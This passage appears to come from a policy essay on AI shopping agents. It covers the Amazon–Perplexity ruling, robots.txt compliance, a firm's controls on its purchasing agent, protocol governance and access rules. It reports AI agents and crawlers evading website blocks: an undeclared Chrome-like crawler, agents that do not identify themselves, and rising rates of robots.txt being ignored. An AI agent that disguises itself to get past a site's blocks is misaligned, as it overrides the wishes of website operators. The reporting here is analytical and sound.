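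The Ninth Circuit's decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information by doing so, and causes a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. As the court understood the software, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the browser on the user's computer loads Amazon's page. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the Assistant is only a tool.

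In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon's evidence of lasting harm also failed to convince the court. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a further concern that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, had asked the court to reject that reading.

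The ruling is narrow. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity broke a contract or is liable for harm under other laws, and it said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley notes that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose servers contact the website directly, might lead to a different result. AgentCo runs its purchasing agent on cloud computers that connect straight to Northside, so the decision protects it less than it protects Comet.

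The ruling gives developers a legal reason to run agents in the customer's own browser, where shops find them hardest to recognise. Controls that depend on telling agents and people apart could therefore cover fewer agents.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left the ruling in place in September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

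Amazon can still use technical blocks. In September it blocked Meta's Muse assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods, according to Constantin. Meta has since begun signing some of Muse's requests, but that may not end the block, because Amazon also claims the right to refuse agents that identify themselves.

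### Whether bots obey robots.txt

Websites have a much older way to tell bots to stay out. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which bots may fetch which pages. Like MCP's labels, the file is only a hint. It doesn't block anything, and the standard that defines it, published in 2022, states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation.

*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tracked how 130 bots that identified themselves responded to changes in the robots.txt rules on a university's websites over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt on its customers' sites rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second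 quarter of 2025. TollBit profits if publishers worry about this, and its customers may not be typical. Such figures also tend to miss bots that pose as ordinary browsers, so the real rate could be higher.

Much of the disagreement concerns fetches that a user requests. Crawlers collect pages in advance for a search index or for training a model, whereas a user-triggered agent opens a page because someone has just asked about it. Google and Perplexity both state in their documentation that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a person made the request. This is reasonable for one page, since a browser doesn't check robots.txt when a person clicks a link, but it is less convincing when one question leads an agent to open 200 pages.

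In August 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites whose robots.txt files barred all bots, then asked Perplexity's service about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that after sites blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, Perplexity used an undeclared one that resembled Chrome. ChatGPT's agent stopped when it found the robots.txt rule. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misunderstood requests made for users and had attributed another company's traffic to Perplexity. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

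According to PPC Land, Amazon added bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its robots.txt file in the same month. An agent that works inside a customer's browser and identifies itself as Chrome doesn't match any name in such a file, so a website can't use the file to target the agent separately from the customer.

### Sealing off the other routes

A firm has much more control over its own agents than a website has over strangers' agents. It can configure the network so that the purchasing agent's computer reaches only the model and the gateway. It can also remove saved cards and passwords from the agent's browser, and ask suppliers to accept orders on its account only with the gateway's key. If these measures raised *c* from 0.6 to 0.95 and lowered *d* from 0.5 to 0.1, the net reduction would rise from 27% to 77%.

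Some suppliers have no API. The firm could route a browser through the gateway to order from them, but clicks and web pages are harder to check than an amount in a labelled field, so it would rely more on the limits on its payment card. An employee in a hurry can also order through a personal AI assistant and claim the money back, which bypasses both the gateway and the card. The firm can discourage this by making the approved route quick and checking expense claims for goods the agent normally buys.

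### Duties on operators

Lawmakers could require companies to identify their agents to websites, or forbid companies to get around a website's blocks. A narrow precedent in the United States is a 2016 federal law that bans people from circumventing the security measures ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission didn't bring its first cases under the law until 2021, so the ban did little by itself for several years.

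A duty on operators can be enforced against AgentCo, which has an office, customers and money to lose. It is much less likely to be enforced against someone who runs an open-weight model at home. In the example with 1,000 agents, bringing the 900 careful agents up to full coverage would reduce total harm by less than one further percentage point. The duty would help more if it changed the behaviour of large commercial products that now use websites without disclosing it.

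Someone also has to decide who counts as the operator. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the Perplexity ruling with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands it, RMG supplied software that brokers used to buy up tickets. He asks whether, under the reasoning in the Perplexity ruling, Ticketmaster would now have to sue the brokers instead. If websites can only enforce their terms against users, people would have to check whether each site allows agents before using one, and could break a contract without realising it. A law that made the agent's developer responsible for checking would avoid this, since Perplexity can read Amazon's terms more easily than millions of shoppers can.

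### Liability for services that accept unidentified agents

A law or a card network's rules could instead make Northside bear the loss when it accepts an order from an unidentified agent and the order is fraudulent or unauthorised. Shops would then have a reason to build agent channels and to refuse risky orders that arrive outside them. The card networks used the same method to get shops to install chip readers.

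But a shop could easily tell whether it had a chip reader, and it can't reliably tell whether a customer is an agent. To be safe, Northside might demand identification from everyone, which would end customers' anonymity and lose some sales. Northside earns $18 on each toner order, so if an identity check drives away 2% of honest buyers, it costs about 36 cents per order. Each fraudulent order loses Northside $162, so the check pays for itself only if it prevents more than one fraudulent order in every 450. That might be true of large orders to new addresses but not of a regular customer's paper, so a liability rule should apply only above a certain amount or to orders with clear warning signs.

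## Lock-in, market power and who sets the rules

If shops have to pay for fraud by unidentified agents, many will accept only agents that a known scheme has approved. Whoever runs that scheme can then decide which agents do business and what approval costs. Any control point that agents can't easily avoid gives its operator similar power, even if the operator built it purely for safety.

### How a control point becomes a source of power

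A shared protocol saves developers a lot of work. If ten AI applications each need a separate connection to 1,000 suppliers, developers have to build 10,000 connections. With a common protocol, each application and each supplier supports it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. Each supplier that joins makes the protocol more useful to applications, and vice versa, which economists call a network effect. As a result, a widely used protocol can beat a better one that has few users.

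Switching costs add to this. To leave AgentCo, the purchasing firm would have to register new keys with three suppliers, sign new mandates and rebuild its purchasing rules. Suppose the move costs $6,000 and the firm plans to use an agent for three years. AgentCo can then charge almost $2,000 a year more than an equally good rival, and the firm would still lose money by switching.

The operator of a directory has power over anyone who needs to be in it. Shops that use Visa's agent protocol check agents against keys in Visa's directory, so an agent whose key isn't listed can't pass. More general agent directories are also starting to appear. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, has taken on one called Agent Name Service, which is meant for finding agents and verifying their identities.

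A company can use its right to refuse service against fraud, but also against competitors. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a business may accept or decline orders from particular agents, and each AI platform decides which businesses can take part. A shop that wants to sell through ChatGPT has to apply. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business API to exclude general-purpose AI chatbots, which compete with its own assistant. Meta said the bots strained a system built for customer service. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the change, and the European Commission opened an investigation.

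### Stuck with a flawed standard

People can be locked into a standard that no company owns and that everyone knows is flawed. One example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989 and which tens of thousands of networks on the internet still use to announce which addresses they can reach. In its original form, BGP gives networks no way to check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008, Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

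Researchers published a design for signed routes in 2000. A simpler system became a standard in 2012. In this system, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce that block. These records didn't cover half of the routes for IPv4 addresses until May 2024. Networks can also use them to check only where a route ends, so an attacker can still falsely claim to be one step away from the right network.

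BGPsec, a standard from 2017, fixes that by having every network on the path add a signature. If a share *q* of networks take part, chosen at random, the chance that a path through *k* networks is fully signed is

*q*ᵏ

If half of all networks use BGPsec, the chance that all four networks on a path use it is about 6%. At 80% participation, it is only 41%. The first networks to install BGPsec would therefore pay for it and get very little protection, and almost none have installed it.

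A signed chain of delegation from the manager to the purchasing agent, its sub-agent and a courier's agent has the same weakness, because it breaks if any one company doesn't support the format. Designers who want a new control to spread should try to make it useful to its first adopter, as a spending cap at the firm's bank is. They should also fix serious flaws in a protocol while it still has few users.

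### Dependent on a company

Card networks are an example of the other kind of lock-in, in which the system works well but its owner sets the terms. Northside needs to accept the cards its customers carry, and the networks generally require a shop that accepts any of their credit cards to accept all of them, including rewards cards with higher fees. If fees are 2%, Northside pays $3.60 on a $180 toner order, a fifth of its $18 profit.

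The networks have also used their rules against competitors. Visa and Mastercard once barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The US Department of Justice sued in 1998, but the rules didn't end until 2004, after the courts rejected them.

Regulators have since tried to cap fees and to give merchants a choice of network. Since 2015, the EU has capped the fee that goes to the cardholder's bank at 0.3% for consumer credit cards. The UK kept that cap, but its payments regulator reported in 2025 that Visa and Mastercard had raised other fees by at least 25% since 2017. US law requires every debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks, so that merchants can pick the cheaper one. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued Visa again, alleging that its contracts penalise merchants and banks for using the alternatives. Visa denies this, and in June 2025 a judge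 refused to dismiss the case.

Card networks now want a similar position with agents. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that they are competing to own both the payments and the rules on who can authorise an agent to pay. A choice between two networks would do little to help Northside if its customers' agents had credentials for only one.

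The two kinds of lock-in need different remedies. Replacing a flawed standard mainly takes coordination, such as a common deadline for switching. A deadline won't help when a company profits from its customers' dependence. Those customers need a cheaper way to leave or a legal right to fair terms.

### Who controls MCP

When the Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new foundation. Linux Foundation (2025) lists its eight top-level (Platinum) members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and it hosts ten projects.

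A company's influence over the Agentic AI Foundation depends on its dues. Platinum members pay $350,000 for a guaranteed seat on the governing board, but all eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect representatives to shared seats. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free but have no vote. The board also appointed a technical committee, with one person from each Platinum member, to review new projects (Agentic AI Foundation).

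These members don't vote on changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's governance rules, individuals hold the technical posts and no company has a reserved seat. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the core maintainers, currently six people besides themselves. Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to the governance rules, and it needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and approval from the Linux Foundation entity that holds the project.

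This stops a company from buying a vote on the protocol, but it gives two people a lot of power. They and the core maintainers also set the priorities. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap says that proposals in its five priority areas get faster review and have the best chance of acceptance, because maintainers' time is scarce. Companies that pay engineers to work on MCP can therefore shape it much more than Northside can.

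MCP's open licence lets dissatisfied users copy the specification and develop a different version as a last resort. Threatening to do so gives them little leverage once millions of programs use the original, because almost none of those programs would support the new version at first.

### Who controls the other protocols

Different bodies govern the main payment protocols. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, saying this would keep the protocol "platform-agnostic and community-led". Coinbase completed its transfer of x402 in July, and Linux Foundation (2026) lists 40 members of the new foundation that manages it. OpenAI and Stripe still jointly govern the Agentic Commerce Protocol as its founding maintainers, and the project describes a neutral foundation as a future step. Meta also helped to build the protocol, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Bacudo (2026) reports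 in *Amazon, Meta & Microsoft join UCP technical council* that the Universal Commerce Protocol's technical council doubled to ten companies in April.

| Protocol or body | Who decides on changes | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP | lead and core maintainers | foundation members and contributors' employers |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | members of a FIDO working group | FIDO members |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | the companies developing it |
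| Universal Commerce Protocol | ten-company council | the companies developing it |
| x402 | the x402 Foundation | its members |
| IETF, including Web Bot Auth | participants by rough consensus, then a steering group | meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society |
| W3C | its members, for formal standards | mostly its members |
| NIST | agency staff, usually after public comment | US taxpayers |

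Anyone can join an IETF discussion without paying, and people take part as individuals. The W3C has a free community group on agent protocols, but the group's reports aren't formal standards. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, alongside work on how to identify and authorise agents. NIST's guidance is voluntary, although government buyers can require their suppliers to follow it.

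The same companies appear in many of these bodies. Google is a Platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation, sits on the Universal Commerce Protocol's council and belongs to the x402 Foundation. Its staff help chair the FIDO Alliance group on how agents prove who they act for. PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* points out that Stripe helps govern a protocol that competes with the one it co-developed. This overlap may make the protocols easier to combine, since the same engineers know several of them, but it also leaves small shops and consumers with little say. If Northside has fewer than 100 employees and isn't yet a Linux Foundation member, the cheapest voting tier of the Agentic AI Foundation would cost it $10,000, or the profit on about 556 toner sets.

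### Changing MCP without breaking it

A protocol is less likely to end up like BGP if its maintainers can retire bad features on a schedule. MCP's maintainers at first had no consistent way to do this. They added support for sending several requests together in March 2025 and removed it three months later, while other features stayed "deprecated" with no end date.

The Model Context Protocol's final deprecation rule classes every feature as active, deprecated or removed. A feature must normally stay deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the version that first marks it deprecated. A feature deprecated in the 28 July 2026 version can therefore normally be removed only in a version released on or after 28 July 2027. If a proposal to deprecate a feature names a replacement, the replacement must already be active. The core maintainers can shorten the wait to ninety days if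 the feature has a security flaw that has no fix and is either being exploited or described in a published security warning.

The May announcement of the release candidate said that removing a feature would need a separate proposal. The final rule dropped that requirement, so once the time is up the core maintainers can remove the feature while preparing a release. They can also leave it in place for years.

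If a future version of MCP deprecated the copied headers that the firm's gateway reads, the official developer kits would have to mark them as deprecated, and the firm would usually have at least a year to adapt. But a developer who doesn't use an official kit or read the change log would get no warning. A developer who rarely updates could also miss the warning if their kit supports only the latest version of MCP, because they could skip from a version released before the warning to one without the feature. The maintainers acknowledge both problems. They also can't make anyone upgrade, so old servers may keep using an unsafe feature after its removal from the specification.

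Extensions let developers add features without changing the core specification. Each extension has its own name, maintainers and version number, and the client and server tell each other which ones they support. If only one side supports an extension, they can still communicate without it. That works well for a new kind of user interface but less well for a safety feature. If an approval step were an extension, an agent could still place orders through a server that lacked it, unless the firm's gateway blocked such servers. If a few large AI applications required an extension, it would be compulsory in practice, even if the specification made it optional.

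New features in MCP's core specification also need a matching test before they become final. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, argues that without shared tests, developers interpret a specification differently, and the standard can slowly become whatever the largest implementation does. Jones is a vice-president of the foundation that hosts MCP, but the argument is sound. A small company can use a public test to show that its software follows the standard, even if a large competitor's software behaves differently.

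### The case for leaving most of it to companies

Chan expects companies to build most of the controls for users, as well as the systems that connect agents to websites, since websites want to admit useful agents and keep out harmful ones. Some evidence supports this. MCP, AP2 and x402 all came from companies, and PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rivals are working together on protocols so that their agents can communicate.

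Chan finds only one gap that clearly needs government action. If the purchasing firm's agent shows Northside an official business ID, the government that issued the ID has to let Northside check it, for instance by publishing a public key. This requires little extra work where digital IDs already exist.

The case for intervention is also stronger for failures that spread across many companies. Chan suggests monitoring that combines anonymised data on agents from different firms, much as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council monitors risks across the financial system. Congress created that council only after the 2008 crisis. Even if companies share this data with each other, outside researchers may not get it.

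Chan recommends that governments start by monitoring security, equal treatment of agents and compatibility between systems. For example, consumer agencies could test whether an interface secretly gives some agents higher rate limits. If they found a serious problem, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to agree on standards, or set up a trusted institution. Chan also warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, and that people may avoid government-built ones for fear of surveillance.

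### The case for public duties now

*AI Agents and Memory*, by Matt Steinberg and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, argues that governments should treat MCP as infrastructure before a few companies become too entrenched. They want US agencies to set baseline standards and to forbid discrimination against outside services that connect to agents. They also call for ways to dispute or override an agent's important decisions.

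Steinberg and Trivedi's main concern is the information an agent collects about its user. An agent with a record of a person's habits, documents and past requests works better, so the person uses it more and the record grows. A competitor with an equally good model would have to start without that record. They therefore want users to have a right to move it to another provider. They note that companies already restrict access to their APIs and give their own agents better connections.

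The brief attributes too much of this memory to MCP. The protocol carries requests and results, but the AI application and the services determine what is kept, so a duty to make memory portable should fall on them. The brief also says that MCP lacks a standard way to delegate access, which is partly out of date because the protocol now has detailed authorisation rules. Neither point affects the argument about switching costs.

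Both sides accept that monitoring is useful and that regulators may do the job badly, but they disagree about whether to wait for evidence of harm. Chan wrote that it was not yet clear whether favouritism would arise. Meta's change to WhatsApp's terms suggests that it can, because Meta offers a chatbot of its own while excluding others. Waiting does little harm while firms can still switch interfaces easily, but it does much more once they depend on one.

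### What access rules have achieved

Financial regulators have long had to decide who may use essential systems. The international principles for financial market infrastructures require "objective, risk-based, and publicly disclosed criteria for participation". Under these principles, an operator may exclude a bank that might not pay what it owes, but it should use the least restrictive rule that manages the risk. It should also publish its procedure for suspending members.

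Applied to agents, the principle would let a payment network refuse an operator that can't revoke stolen keys, but not one just for competing with the network's own agent. The principle has helped some newcomers. In 2018 TransferWise, now Wise, became the first non-bank company to settle payments directly through the Bank of England. But it leaves payment system operators a lot of discretion. Custodia, a US bank for digital assets, applied for a Federal Reserve account in 2020 and was refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in October 2025.

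Europe's open-banking rules go further. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gives customers the right to let a licensed company read their account or start a payment. The bank can't charge for this access or insist on a contract. These duties took full effect in 2019.

PSD2 didn't set one technical standard, and the quality of banks' interfaces varied widely. The UK, which also adopted the directive, had ordered its nine largest banks to fund a common standard, and open banking there passed 15 million users in July 2025. EU negotiators agreed on replacement rules in November 2025 that are meant to remove the obstacles some banks had created. Under PSD2, if a bank's dedicated interface fails, licensed companies can usually use the customer website instead, but they have to identify themselves. A similar rule would suit AI agents well. It could settle much of the argument between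 Amazon and Perplexity, because Amazon would know which agent was visiting and customers could still use the agent.

The United States has tried to create a similar right under section 1033 of a 2010 law. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finished a rule that would have prohibited banks from charging for access, and banks sued at once. After a change of government, the bureau told the court that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a judge barred the bureau from enforcing the rule in the meantime. By November 2025, JPMorgan Chase had signed paid agreements with the companies behind more than 95% of the data requests it receives. When firms build on access without a settled legal right to it, the price can change later.

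The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to let users move their data and, for some services, to give competitors access to the features their own products use. App stores, search engines and social networks must publish fair access terms, including a way to settle disputes. The main duties began in March 2024. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, and both companies appealed. Apple has held some features back from EU users, blaming the law. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that its own assistant uses.

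The Act can cover virtual assistants, but card networks aren't on its list of services. A protocol such as MCP also has no owner with millions of users to regulate, so access duties would have to apply to the companies that run important servers, directories and payment systems. Europe's experience suggests that such a duty needs a minimum standard for the interface and a rule on price. Without them, the operator can comply by offering a slow or expensive interface.

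### Outages and wrongful exclusion

Each control point an order must pass can also stop it by failing. If an order needs five services that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five are available together 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). The agent then can't buy anything for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine hours if it needed only one service.

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare made many websites, including ChatGPT, unreachable for hours. A file used by its bot-detection system had grown too large for the software reading it. The firm using the agent should decide in advance what happens when one of its own controls fails. If the weekly budget check is down, the gateway should refuse orders, but if only the price-page log is unavailable, it can usually still let the agent read prices.

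A mistaken exclusion can last much longer than an outage. Mastercard keeps a list, called MATCH, of merchants whose acquirers dropped them for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. Other acquirers check the list before taking on a merchant, and an entry normally stays for five years. A merchant listed in error generally has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to correct the entry. A shared list of bad agents could work the same way, so that one company's mistake shuts an honest operator out of thousands of shops.

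### Reducing the dependence

Open specifications help because they let competitors build compatible software, but they don't give anyone the right to use the services behind them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol is open, for example, yet a shop still has to apply to each AI platform.

Portable credentials make it cheaper for the firm to change provider. If it signs orders with a key on its own domain instead of AgentCo's, its suppliers can still recognise it after it switches. It should also be able to export its purchasing rules and order history in a common format. If these steps cut the switching cost from $6,000 to $600, AgentCo could overcharge by only about $200 a year. An operator's record of past orders should be portable too, but it has to include the bad orders, or dishonest operators will leave them out when they move.

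Having several certifiers protects honest operators but can let more dishonest ones through. Suppose a single certifier wrongly rejects 1% of honest operators, shutting out 100 of every 10,000, and wrongly approves 10% of dishonest ones. If there were three such certifiers making independent mistakes, and shops accepted approval from any of them, almost no honest operator would be shut out. But a dishonest operator that applied to all three would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of at least one approval. Certifiers that compete for fees may also lower their standards, as TRUSTe's record suggests. Shops can limit this by accepting only certifiers that meet a common minimum standard.

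Published criteria let operators see what they must fix and outsiders see whether a company is keeping competitors out. A service can publish its rules, such as how fast an operator must revoke a stolen key, without revealing the signals it uses to detect fraud. Figures on refusals would also give regulators some of the evidence Chan wants them to gather before acting.

An appeal is the only one of these remedies that helps an operator after a wrongful refusal. A service that suspects fraud should be able to block an agent immediately, but it should then give a reason and, on appeal, have someone else review the decision within days. If a refusal covers many shops, the reviewer should be independent of the company that runs the list. Similarly, UK rules that took effect in April 2026 generally require payment providers to give 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account under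 a new contract, with exceptions for suspected crime. Reviewing appeals costs money, and agents could file thousands, so a service could limit appeals to operators that have identified themselves.
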